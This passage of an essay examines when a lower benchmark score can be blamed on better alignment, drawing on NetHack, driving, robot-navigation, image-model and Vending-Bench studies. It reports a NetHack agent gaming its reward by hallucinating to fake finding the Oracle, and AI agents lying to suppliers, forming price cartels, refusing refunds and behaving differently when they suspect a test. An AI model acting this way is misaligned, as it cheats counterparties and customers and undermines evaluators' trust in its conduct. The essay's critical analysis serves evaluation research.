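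The Motif paper describes the resulting play as closer to a human player's. An agent trained on the game score hurried down into the dungeon, where the monsters are more dangerous. The Motif agent killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. It killed its pet in 33% of cases, compared with 99% for the agent trained on the score. Killing the pet earns points, and a living pet kills monsters that the player could have killed for points.

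Motif's agent also achieved the higher game score, so there was no shortfall to explain. But inferring alignment from the agent's survival and its sparing of the pet is the same step that B's makers take when they infer it from a distance of 0.5 metres, and it also reaches grade 3. Klissarov and colleagues assume that most people would not kill the pet unless the game forced them to. That is probably right, but the agent's rate of killing the pet, one in three, is still high, and it varied widely. The rate also depended on the instructions. When the researchers told Llama 2 to prefer agents that engage in combat, the new reward model gave more weight to a message about attacking the little dog.

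Survival turned out to be a poor sign of alignment when Klissarov and colleagues added a second reward. One NetHack task rewards the agent for finding the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. With this reward added to the one from Llama 2, the agent succeeded in about 30% of attempts, though nobody had reported meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. But the agent almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose corpse causes hallucinations, then killed and ate it. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters. The agent stayed near a monster without attacking until the monster happened to look like the Oracle, which the game counted as success.

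Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that each produce acceptable behaviour can produce unwanted behaviour when added together. The trick required the agent to stay alive for a very long time, which they had counted as a sign of alignment. A reworded prompt with nearly the same meaning led to an agent that went down and looked for the Oracle as intended. An agent can therefore live a long time whether it plays honestly or cheats.

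The success rate was misleading too, this time in the agent's favour. The researchers found this by examining how the agent played, and changed the test so that finding the Oracle counted only if the agent was not hallucinating. The agent still succeeded on the stricter test, but less often. Likewise, if B's makers think delivery time misses something, they can write down a better measure and accept whatever B scores on it.

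### How ties can hide the winner

Even with blinded raters, the published figure may not show which model won. *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that plans a car's path for the next four seconds and proposes several candidate paths for each scene. A standard metric is the average distance between a planned path and the one a human driver took. "minADE" is this distance for the closest candidate, and "meanADE" is the average over all candidates. Lower is better for both.

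Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model on recordings of "aggressive" driving, rewarding it more the closer it stayed to the recorded paths. On test scenes of the same kind, minADE worsened from 0.775 to 0.876. Blinded raters judged the tuned model "better or equal" in 75% of comparisons with the original.

Li and colleagues attribute the worse minADE to reduced variety among the candidates, rather than to a gain in preference alignment. Fine-tuning made the candidates more alike, and their measure of diversity fell from 0.36 to 0.26, so there was less chance that one would land very close to the human's path. The average candidate moved closer, and meanADE improved from 1.49 to 1.12. A second version, tuned by ordinary supervised learning, fits this explanation because it kept its diversity and had a better minADE of 0.725. Raters judged this version better than or equal to the original in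 65% of comparisons.

Li and colleagues didn't rely on distance alone, because they thought it measured style badly. A planned path can be too fast or too slow compared with the human's, and so get a worse score, whether or not it overtakes the cyclist ahead. That was a good reason to ask people. The trouble lies in how they counted the answers. Their rate is

better-or-equal rate = share of wins + share of ties

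When they compute the same rate for the other model, the ties count again. These three invented results would all give the tuned model 75%:

| Tuned model wins | Ties | Tuned model loses | Tuned model "better or equal" | Original "better or equal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0% | 25% | 75% | 75% − 50% = 25% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| 20% | 55% | 25% | 75% | 80% |

In the last row, raters prefer the original more often than the tuned model, yet the tuned model's reported figure would still be 75%. The published figure shows only that the tuned model lost about 25% of the comparisons. It won more often than it lost only if it won more than about 25%, so fewer than about half of the comparisons could have been ties. The version with supervised learning lost about 35%, so for it to have won more often than it lost, ties would have to be below about 30%.

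Publishing the original's rate as well would solve the problem. The two rates add up to 100% plus the share of ties, so rates of 75% and 80% would mean a 55% share of ties. Reporting wins, ties and losses separately would be simpler.

There may have been few ties, because Li and colleagues hand-picked 199 clips in which the original model had clearly departed from the required style. But this choice favours almost any rival. Two equally good models might each match the style in half of all scenes, independently of each other. If the researchers keep only scenes where the first model fails, the second will win half of them by matching the style and tie the rest by also failing, so its better-or-equal rate will be 100%. A random sample of scenes would show that the models are equally good.

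Five professional annotators who regularly label driving styles judged which path better met the requirement to drive aggressively. An annotator who would hate to ride in such a car should still have chosen the more aggressive path. The result is therefore evidence about whether the model drives in a specified style. It doesn't show that passengers would like the ride, or that cyclists would like being overtaken. For the narrower claim about style, the study comes close to grade 5, as long as the annotators had not also labelled the training data.

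### Leaving out the failed runs

Researchers can also distort a comparison by leaving out some of the runs. In their work on off-road robots, Nayak and colleagues began by comparing a robot trained on the task reward alone with one trained on the task reward plus a reward learned from human choices. They first inferred alignment from pictures of the robots' paths, but those pictures show only runs in which both robots reached the goal without a collision.

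The first robot succeeded in 67.5% of runs and the second in 77.5%. If their failures were unrelated, both would succeed in about 52% of matched runs, so the pictures could represent only about half of them. The pictures never include a robot that hits an obstacle, however relevant the crash is to clearance.

The selection probably did not flatter the second robot here, since it failed less often than the first. Its average path was also slightly shorter, 10.92 against 11.02, so there was no shortfall to explain. With robot B, the same habit could do real damage. Suppose that B's 0.5 metres came only from trips on which it touched nobody, and that these were 60 trips out of 100. If it bumped into someone on each of the other 40, at a distance of zero, its average over all the trips would be

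0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3 metres

That is no better than A's average, and A doesn't bump into anyone. A video of only B's successful trips would still make B look considerate.

Nayak and colleagues followed the pictures with their blinded study, which compared several ways of training the reward model. The simplest learned only from which path people chose. The others added the reasons people gave, or regularisation (a penalty that keeps the learned reward small and smooth), or both. These are the results at the larger of the two weights on the learned reward:

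| Training of the reward model | Clearance | Success | Annotators' choices won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 1.78 | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 2.01 | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Choices and regularisation | 2.05 | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| All three (the full method) | 2.18 | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Nayak and colleagues report win rates without naming the opponent, so the rates mean little on their own. Each of the three more elaborate versions probably competed against the version trained on choices only, because their average win rate and its win rate add up to about 100%. The three won 76.1% on average, and the version trained on choices only won 23.1%. At the smaller weight, the figures were 67.0% and 33.1%.

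If that is right, the annotators never compared any of these robots with the one trained on the task reward alone. Their blinded votes support the claim that reasons and regularisation improve a reward model. The broader claim, that adding a learned human reward makes the robot behave more as people prefer, still rests on the selected pictures and on features such as smoothness, which are grade 3 evidence.

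In the same table, the full method succeeded less often than regularisation without reasons (73.3% against 81.7%) but kept a wider clearance from obstacles. Nayak and colleagues present this as a trade-off between safety and completing the task, but their success rate also measures safety because it counts collisions as failures. Some of the full method's extra failures may have been collisions. If it did collide more often, its wider average clearance would hardly make it safer.

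The votes don't suggest that people valued the extra clearance. The full method won 80.0% and its simpler rival 81.8%, a difference well within the variation among three annotators. The annotators probably never compared these two versions directly, so the near-tie is indirect evidence. Nayak and colleagues could find out whether people would accept more failures for a wider clearance by asking new raters to compare the two directly, with the failed runs included.

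## Checking the claim in language and image models

In image generation, researchers have shown that a model can score worse than its predecessors even though people much prefer its pictures. Claims about language models are harder to check, because the lower score and the evidence that people prefer the model often come from different tasks or different opponents. Claims about agents that run a simulated business are also hard to check because an agent may lose money either by behaving well or by being easy to cheat.

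### A worse score for better-liked pictures

Podell, English and colleagues (2023), in *SDXL*, presented a model that makes pictures from written prompts. They compared it with two older models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, on the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far a set of generated pictures is from a set of real ones. A neural network trained to recognise objects turns each picture into a list of numbers. The researcher works out the average list for the real pictures, μ_r, and a table Σ_r of how the numbers vary together, then does the same for the generated pictures to get μ_g and Σ_g. The distance is

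FID = |μ_r − μ_g|² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Tr is the sum of the entries on a table's diagonal. If both sets have the same averages and variation, the distance is zero, so lower is better. The formula doesn't use the prompts or any information about which pictures people like.

On 10,000 examples from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes, SDXL had the worst FID of the three models. Its CLIP score, an automatic measure of how well a picture fits its prompt, was only slightly better than the others'. Podell and colleagues also asked users to pick their favourite of four pictures, one from each of the two older models, one from SDXL alone, and one from SDXL with the refiner, an extra stage that improves fine detail.

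| Model | Share of picks |
|---|---|
| SDXL with refiner | 48.4% |
| SDXL without refiner | 36.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 7.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 6.7% |

If users had picked at random, each model would have received about 25% of the votes. Users chose among four models rather than two, but the Bradley–Terry formula extends to this case by making each model's share proportional to exp(R). On that assumption, SDXL without the refiner would beat Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 36.9 / (36.9 + 7.9), or about 82%, of direct comparisons. The true figure may be higher, because the two versions of SDXL make similar pictures and probably took votes from each other.

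Robot B's makers lack this premise. Podell and colleagues don't report how many users voted or whether they hid the source of each picture, so the study may not reach grade 5. Still, it would take a large bias to produce a margin this wide. They also had independent reason to distrust FID, since Kirstain and colleagues had already found that a better FID on COCO tended to go with less attractive pictures.

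The vote supports a claim about which pictures people like, and people can like a picture for several reasons. In a separate study, Podell and colleagues asked paid raters whether a picture from SDXL or one from Midjourney 5.1, a commercial rival, followed the prompt better. Raters chose SDXL's picture in 54.9% of 17,153 comparisons. This lead was much smaller than the one in the vote, but Midjourney 5.1 was a much stronger model and the question was narrower, so neither study can replace the other.

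Podell and colleagues still used FID to test one of their training techniques, which tells the model the original size of each training picture. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, FID was 39.76 without this information and 36.53 with it. They argue that FID remains reasonable there because the network behind it was trained on ImageNet. This reason concerns the photographs and would have applied just as well if the technique had failed, which counts against the objection that they trusted FID where it favoured their work and rejected it where it didn't. However, they have no preference vote on ImageNet to confirm the result.

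Other researchers soon cited these findings when they discussed their own scores. The paper on PixArt-α, another image model from 2023, cites both SDXL and Kirstain's work as evidence that FID can misjudge visual quality. It also reports its own user study, which the argument needs. A paper that only cites SDXL gets no further than step 2 in the argument of B's makers, because the users who liked SDXL never saw that paper's pictures.

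Despite these criticisms, researchers still use FID, mostly in the setting where Podell and colleagues defended it, which is ranking methods that generate ImageNet pictures by category. It carries less weight for models that work from free text, and in 2024 Jayasumana and colleagues proposed replacing it with a distance based on CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions. Such a replacement may track human judgement better, but it is still a formula, and researchers could excuse a model's poor score on it in the same way.

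### What the word "tax" assumes

InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022, is the best-known example of a language model whose benchmark scores fell while people's preference for it rose. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues started with GPT-3, a model trained to continue text. They fine-tuned it on example answers written by contractors, trained a reward model on the contractors' rankings of other answers, then used that reward model to train the language model further.

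Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in about 85% of comparisons. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with worked examples to help it follow instructions, labellers still preferred InstructGPT in about 71%. Labellers who had supplied no training data had similar preferences to those who had. These results are strong evidence of what one group of people, contractors applying OpenAI's instructions, preferred on one set of tasks, mostly prompts from OpenAI's customers.

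The same training lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax", meaning that their alignment procedure had reduced performance on tasks people may care about. The term is a fair description of what happened, but it also implies that the losses were necessary for the gain in preference, which the preference data don't show.

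The researchers' next experiment suggests that much of the loss was avoidable. During the reward training, they mixed in updates on the kind of text GPT-3 had originally learned from. This reduced the losses on all the benchmarks without making labellers like the answers less. The new version overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation, though it still trailed in translation and on two reading tests. Since the model could recover points without becoming less popular with labellers, the loss of those points was a side effect of how it had been trained rather than a necessary result of giving answers people prefer.

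The tasks also differed, since the labellers compared answers to customers' prompts and the regressions appeared on benchmark questions. Nobody showed that people preferred InstructGPT's worse translations to GPT-3's better ones, and such a preference would be surprising. Citing the 85% to defend a translation score therefore relies on preferences about other tasks. Even preferences about the right task are limited evidence, since raters sometimes approve wrong answers, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had learned to flatter its users.

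### A win against one model and a shortfall against another

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, offered the excuse for GPT-4.5 at its launch in February 2025. He said that it was not a reasoning model and "won't crush benchmarks", and described a different kind of intelligence with "a magic to it". OpenAI also published human preference results, in which testers chose GPT-4.5 over its predecessor, GPT-4o, in about 57% of comparisons on everyday questions and 63% on professional ones.

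Those figures don't supply the missing premise, because they compare GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, and GPT-4.5 scored lower than reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini, not lower than GPT-4o. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering.

| Measure | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
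| Choices GPT-4.5 won against this model | – | 57% to 63% | not published |

Benchmark results and testers' preferences agreed when GPT-4.5 was compared with GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 and o3-mini differed widely in mathematics, but there was no vote between them. GPT-4.5's win rate over GPT-4o can't replace that vote, because it doesn't measure how o3-mini would have done. If people had been equally split between o3-mini and GPT-4o, the Bradley–Terry formula would predict that GPT-4.5 beats o3-mini 57% of the time on everyday questions. If people had instead chosen o3-mini over GPT-4o 60% of the time, the formula would predict that GPT-4.5 beats o3-mini about 47% of the time.

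GPT-4.5 may well have been more pleasant to talk to than o3-mini. Altman also deserves some credit for warning users, before anyone outside OpenAI had tested the model, which measures not to expect much from. But OpenAI presumably had its own benchmark results by then, so the warning was not a blind prediction. A few hundred comparisons of the two models' answers to the same questions would have tested the claim directly.

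### Better conduct and less money in a simulated business

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) was subtitled "Better Alignment, Worse Performance". Andon Labs is a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, and Opus 4.8 was then a new model in Anthropic's Claude series. The model earned much less than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, but apart from some price-fixing, the testers found none of the deception and power-seeking they had seen in recent Claude models.

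Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a year, starting with $500. The agent finds suppliers, bargains with them by email, orders stock, sets prices and handles customers' complaints and refund requests. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and others go out of business. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year. In a second version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with or undercut one another.

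Andon Labs' headline says that Opus 4.8 earned less and behaved better, but Andon Labs did not say that the better behavior caused the lower earnings, and its list of what went wrong points to other causes. The idea is still plausible, since cheating can raise earnings, and the simulation allows a fairly detailed check of where the money went.

Much of the misconduct on record can't explain the gap in the single-player test, because the agent has no competitors at its location. It can't join a price cartel, nor can it use control of supplies to dictate a rival's prices, which Andon Labs had seen earlier Claude models do. Opus 4.8 could still have lost money there through good conduct, mainly by paying refunds and telling suppliers the truth.

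Refunds are too small to matter much. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers models that refused them, and the company's estimate is that refusal gains an agent at most about $424 a run. On the September leaderboard, Opus 4.7 has an average balance of $10,937. Opus 4.8 is not in the top ten, where the lowest balance is $7,343, so the gap between them is at least

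$10,937 − $7,343 = $3,594

Even if Opus 4.8 had paid every refund and Opus 4.7 none, refunds would account for at most about 12% of that gap, assuming the estimate holds for both. This limit doesn't include the cost of honesty towards suppliers, which could be far larger.

### An agent that was easier to cheat

The rival explanation is that Opus 4.8 was a worse trader. Andon Labs found that it sent roughly thirty times as much cash to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. In one run it paid over $9,000 for a "membership". If that run was one of five behind an average, the payment lowered the average by $1,800, more than four times the maximum gain from refusing refunds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, the report released with the model, also lists weak resistance to adversarial agents as part of the problem.

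Opus 4.8 also left its machine half empty for long stretches. In the arena, where customers nearly always buy the cheapest drink, it priced Coke well above its competitors' prices and kept it there after sales stopped. Neither behavior helps customers, suppliers or anyone else, so it would be hard to describe either as considerate.

Comparing the same model at different settings gives better evidence. Andon Labs reran Opus 4.8 with its reasoning effort set to "High" instead of "Max", and the model earned much more, though still less than Opus 4.7. At Max it produced about five times as many reasoning tokens, the pieces of text in which a model works through a problem. These filled its memory sooner, so the software replaced the full record with a summary more than twice as often. The testers suspect that these summaries made the model lose track of its business.

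Andon Labs formed this suspicion after seeing the result and presents it as a hypothesis. It would be easy to test by giving the agent more memory at the Max setting. Earnings jumped whether or not that explanation is right. If Opus 4.8 behaved equally well at High and Max, much of its shortfall at Max had nothing to do with good conduct. Andon Labs doesn't report how the model's conduct at High compared, which is the main gap in this argument.

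The good-conduct explanation remains most plausible for bargaining. Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and Andon Labs had caught Opus 4.7 deceiving people, so some of those discounts may have come from invented offers. In a later test, Opus 5.5 saved 26% with such a lie. It was paying $1.35 for a soda, told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00, and got that price.

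So honesty probably lowered Opus 4.8's balance. The size of the effect depends on how many of Opus 4.7's discounts came from lies rather than persistence, which nobody has measured. One could test this by running Opus 4.7 again with an instruction never to misstate a price. If its balance fell most of the way to Opus 4.8's, honesty would explain most of the gap. If its balance hardly changed, the explanation would be that Opus 4.8 was worse at bargaining.

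### Models that misbehaved and earned less

Anthropic's next model, Claude Fable 5, behaved worse than Opus 4.8 but also did poorly, which suggests that good conduct may not be the main reason for Opus 4.8's poor result. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, and planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies. It earned less than Opus 4.7 at every level of reasoning effort, and in the arena it finished behind both Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

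In Andon Labs' internal business simulations, which are separate from Vending-Bench, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Because the tests are different, these results can't be used to explain the vending-machine balances. With only 12 runs per model, a gap at least this wide would occur about 10% of the time if the two models were equally prone to collude.

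The arena games support the same conclusion. In five of them, Fable 5 was the only agent to propose a cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join, but GPT-5.5 never did. Part of the difference is that Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8. But the share of its emails about coordination was also more than twice as large, so it sent over twelve times as many such emails in total. Fable 5 finished last despite these attempts to collude.

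Fable 5 may have been a weaker trader that would have earned even less without its cartels, so its result doesn't show that misconduct is unprofitable. It does make it harder to infer a model's conduct from its balance. Treating Opus 4.8's low earnings as a sign of good behaviour would mean treating Fable 5's the same way, even though Fable 5 took part in cartels.

The results for Opus 5, released in July 2026, seem at first to restore the link between bad conduct and money. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the model reached a record balance of $11,182, and that it invented supplier bids, ignored refund requests and broke 11 truces with rival agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, broke two truces, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, broke one.

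The Andon Labs leaderboard lists Opus 5's record of $11,182 as a single-player result, although TechRepublic ties it to the competitive runs. Opus 5 had no rivals in that test, so breaking truces or joining cartels cannot have contributed to the record. It came second in the arena round, where it did have rivals. TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, gives final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3.

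The refund figures from the arena fit the earlier estimate. Opus 5 refunded customers $8.54 over six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. If both totals cover the same six games, Opus 5 saved about $108 a game compared with GPT-5.6 Sol by refusing refunds. Its single-player record was also only a small advance. It beat Opus 4.7 by $245, and the leaderboard gives a margin of about $2,000 either way for Opus 5 alone.

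By September two OpenAI models had passed it. Andon Labs gives these average balances for the single-player test, and describes the models' conduct across both versions:

| Model | Balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six arena games |
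| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion, lied to suppliers, refused refunds |

The testers counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it when it wrote, or if its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. This rule is sensible because models often misremember prices. By this standard, the highest earner was also the most honest. This shows that an agent can earn more than any other without lying, so being honest doesn't have to leave a capable agent with a low balance. It doesn't show that honesty raises earnings, since this is only one model and the runner-up lied.

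Refusing to fix prices cannot explain why Opus 5.5 earned $1,947 less than Opus 5, though someone defending the claim might cite it. Opus 5.5 considered and turned down collusion about thirty times, whereas Opus 5 had colluded in every game, but those refusals took place in the arena. The $1,947 difference comes from the single-player test, where Opus 5.5 could not collude and kept lying to suppliers.

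Caution can be mistaken for good conduct too. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (November 2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth. It kept suspecting that it was being tested, and took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and a customer's complaint for an exam question. It placed orders too small for the wholesale discount and bargained weakly. Its written reasoning suggests that it thought everyone it dealt with might be fake, though from the balance and order book alone it could pass for a prudent agent that doesn't squeeze its suppliers.

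### Whose preference the prompt expresses

So far, "better aligned" has been used broadly to mean less lying, collusion and power-seeking, which is how Andon Labs uses the term. The narrower sense, alignment with preferences, requires someone whose preferences count, and the test includes only the wishes of the business's imaginary owner. Andon Labs tells the agent in its system prompt (the instructions it receives at the start) that its main goal is to maximise profits and that it will be judged solely on its bank balance.

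If "aligned" means doing what the owner asked, then the balance is close to a direct measure of alignment, and Opus 4.8 was less aligned than Opus 4.7. Customers would want low prices and prompt refunds. A cartel benefits the rival agents in it at customers' expense. The fraudulent wholesalers had the best reason to prefer Opus 4.8, since they received thirty times as much from it as from Opus 4.7.

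A prompt seldom lists everything its author cares about, and most real owners would presumably object to an agent that fixes prices in their name, since they would face the lawsuit. That assumption is reasonable, but nobody asked any owners. The simulation also removes most of what an owner would worry about. TechRepublic notes that agents could report misconduct to a management address, but it always sent the same automatic reply and nobody intervened. At one point Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money because there was no clear penalty.

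*Andon Labs*, an outside summary of what Anthropic published about its model Mythos Preview, describes an arena prompt that put more pressure on agents by threatening the less profitable ones with shutdown. An agent that colludes under such a prompt is doing what the prompt rewards, and one that refuses is following some other standard, perhaps one from its training, so someone could call either agent aligned.

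Even the owner's interest in money differs from the score. The balance leaves out what it costs to run the model, which Andon Labs puts at $810 a year for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. With those fees subtracted, the lead of $1,087 shrinks to

($15,515 − $810) − ($14,428 − $104) = $381

An owner might gladly give up $381 for an agent that doesn't lie to suppliers, or might not care. The owner's answer would be the kind of preference robot B's makers need, with a stated person and price.

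Andon Labs found that when Opus 4.8 turned down unethical actions, it usually reasoned about possible punishment, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reasoned about ethics and integrity. Opus 4.8 also often recognised that it was in a simulation. An agent that behaves well because it expects a penalty may stop when it sees that there is none, and Santos-Grueiro argues that a fixed set of tests can miss this kind of difference. Opus 4.8's conduct was also only relatively good, since it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34% after agreeing to one cartel.

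### A shortfall blamed on safeguards

People can also cite safeguards to present a low score as a strength. Some of Anthropic's recent models have filters that redirect requests that look dangerous to a weaker model. If Fable 5 does badly on an outside benchmark, its defenders can say that the low score was due to the filters rather than the model. Unlike most explanations of this type, this one can be checked against a record, because the software logs each fallback.

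The log sets a limit on how much the safeguards can explain. Let f be the share of benchmark tasks on which at least one fallback occurred. Without the filters, only those tasks could have turned out differently, so

score without fallbacks ≤ reported score + f

In a hypothetical case, Fable 5 solves 60% of tasks, a rival solves 70%, and the log records fallbacks on 4% of tasks. Even if Fable 5 failed all of those tasks and would have solved every one without the filters, its score would have reached only 64%, so at least six of the ten missing points need another explanation. If the weaker fallback model solved some of those tasks, the filters can account for even less of the gap, because those tasks already count toward the 60%.

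If fallbacks occurred on 15% of tasks, the safeguards could explain all of the gap or none of it. The evaluator could compare the two models on the 85% of tasks without a fallback. If Fable 5 still scored lower there, the filters would not be the only cause. If it scored the same, that would support the explanation, although the tasks that trigger the filters may also be harder for Fable 5. Rerunning those tasks with the filters off would show how much of the gap the filters caused.

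Evaluators can make this easier by labelling their results. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares commercial models, lists the newer Fable 5.1 as "max with fallback". Fable 5.1 scored 66 on the company's general index, five points above GPT-6 Astra, so there was no lower score to explain. Readers can see from the label that a second model may have contributed to the 66. If the fallback rate were printed beside it, they could estimate how much.

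## Choosing whose preference counts and what form it takes

Before B's makers can measure a preference, they have to decide whose preference it is and what it is about. The prompt in the vending simulation specified an owner and a goal, but in the corridor, several groups of people want different things from a robot.

### Whose preference

Whether robot A or robot B is "more aligned" can't be settled until the makers say whose preferences count. The customer gets a parcel eight seconds sooner from A and never sees how it passed people on the way. Passers-by, who have no interest in when the parcel arrives, get 20 centimetres more room from B. A safety engineer might also favour B because the wider gap leaves some margin if a person steps sideways. The company operating the robots may care most about the number of deliveries, and with trips back to back, A makes 90 an hour and B makes 75.

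Pooling everyone's votes still involves choosing whose preference counts, because the mix of people in the sample can decide the winner. Suppose 70% of customers prefer A and 80% of passers-by prefer B. In a sample with equal numbers of each, B wins 55% of the votes. With three customers for every passer-by, B gets 42.5% and loses, even though nobody has changed their mind. The makers could report the groups separately. If they want a single verdict, they need to say how much weight each group gets and why, which is a judgement about fairness that they can't derive from the votes.

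### What they judge, when, and how they show it

People can judge the outcome (a parcel at the door after 48 seconds), the manner (how B went past them), or the whole run. A passer-by who likes how much room B leaves in a short clip might like B less after watching it hesitate at every corner.

A person's preference may also depend on when they are asked. A distance of 0.3 metres may alarm them at first. After a month with the robots, they may hardly notice A, or they may dread it. Their answer may change again if they learn that A has knocked over a colleague.

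The makers can ask people what they prefer or infer it from what they do, such as whether passers-by take another corridor or customers pay extra for faster delivery. Behaviour isn't necessarily better evidence, because a person may step aside for B out of politeness, and customers can't choose a robot the company doesn't offer. Even two kinds of stated preference can conflict. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite a 1971 finding that people sometimes choose one option over another but score the rejected option higher.

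### What a choice between two clips expresses

Most preference-learning methods assume that a person comparing two clips favours the one with the larger sum of rewards, or partial return. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people often judge clips by regret, which is how far the behaviour departs from the best possible decisions.

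In one of their examples, a car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The scrape costs points and the speeding has cost none so far, so partial return favours the car that is about to crash. Regret favours the car that escaped. When chance plays no part in what happens, the formula is

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end))

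V is the highest total reward still available from a given position. Imagine a robot that loses one point per step until it reaches a door five steps away, so that V(start) is −5. In one clip it takes two steps towards the door, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2. Their regrets differ:

- towards the door: −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0
- away from the door: −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4

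Knox and colleagues use a task like this to show how correct labels can produce a wrong reward. Suppose a person labels clips exactly by partial return, and so calls this pair a tie. A reward of −1 per step fits that label, but so does +1 per step, under which both clips total +2. Adding any constant to the reward at every step raises the totals of two clips of equal length by the same amount, so comparing them cannot reveal the constant. But the robot's behaviour depends on it. With −1 per step the robot hurries to the door, whereas with +1 it earns more the longer it stays away, so it never delivers the parcel.

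Labels based on regret would prevent this. They favour the clip in which the robot approaches the door, and a reward of +1 per step can't explain that choice.

To test which account fits real people, Knox and colleagues taught participants the scoring of a small delivery game and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. Regret predicted these preferences better than partial return. When the researchers' measure of error is converted to a probability, the regret model typically gave a person's actual answer about 57% and the partial return model about 54%, where guessing gives 50%. Neither model predicts individual choices well, but the choice of model still affected training when there were few preferences. Assuming regret then produced a near-optimal driver more often, although both assumptions worked with large sets.

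A sequel, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), considers what happens when labels reflect regret but the algorithm treats them as if they reflected sums of rewards. The algorithm then learns how much worse each action is than the best one, and uses that as the reward. The sequel investigates whether this explains why the usual assumption often works in practice even though it describes people badly.

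Researchers can also influence which kind of preference people express. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), participants all learned the same scoring rules. Showing them each clip's partial return or its regret moved their choices towards the measure they were shown. Training people to use one of the two measures had a similar effect. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect in some settings but not others.

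B's makers need to word their question carefully, because raters can honestly disagree about which robot did better. If B brakes because someone is about to step out of a doorway, a rater who judges progress during the clip will mark it down, while one who judges the decision will approve.

### The same paths on different screens

The display can matter as well as the question. de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, showed 31 people pairs of paths that a simulated robot took around a standing person. Each participant judged the same 25 pairs in virtual reality and in two flat videos, one from the standing person's viewpoint and one from above.

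On average, participants gave the same answer on any two of these displays for 67% to 69% of the pairs. Where their answers differed, the paths they chose on flat screens tended to be shorter and straighter, and sometimes passed closer to the person. The same rater may therefore prefer A when watching from above and B when wearing a headset.

Ordinary inconsistency could account for much of the disagreement, because nobody judged the same pair twice in the same display. Suppose that each participant has a fixed leaning on every pair and answers in line with it 81% of the time. Two answers then agree with probability

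0.81² + 0.19² ≈ 0.69

This matches the observed rate even if the display had no effect. Repeating a few pairs within each display would have separated the two explanations. The researchers also ran no significance tests on the differences between the chosen paths.

They then trained a robot on the choices from each display and measured it over 1,000 simulated trips:

| Choices used in training | Closest distance to the person | Time |
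|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality | 1.33 m | 9.6 s |
| Video from the person's viewpoint | 1.28 m | 11.0 s |
| Video from above | 1.20 m | 9.7 s |
| None (baseline) | 1.25 m | 9.8 s |

The same 31 people supplied all three sets of choices. The robot trained on their choices in virtual reality kept further away than the baseline, and the one trained on their choices from above came closer. The robot trained on video from the person's viewpoint took 12% longer than the baseline, and de Heuvel and colleagues called it overly conservative. They could easily have called it better aligned, since it had learned from human preferences and collided slightly less often.

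### Reliability, validity and disagreement

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, which here is a specified preference of a specified group of people. A stopwatch can time B very reliably, but the makers can't use it to find out whether passers-by feel comfortable.

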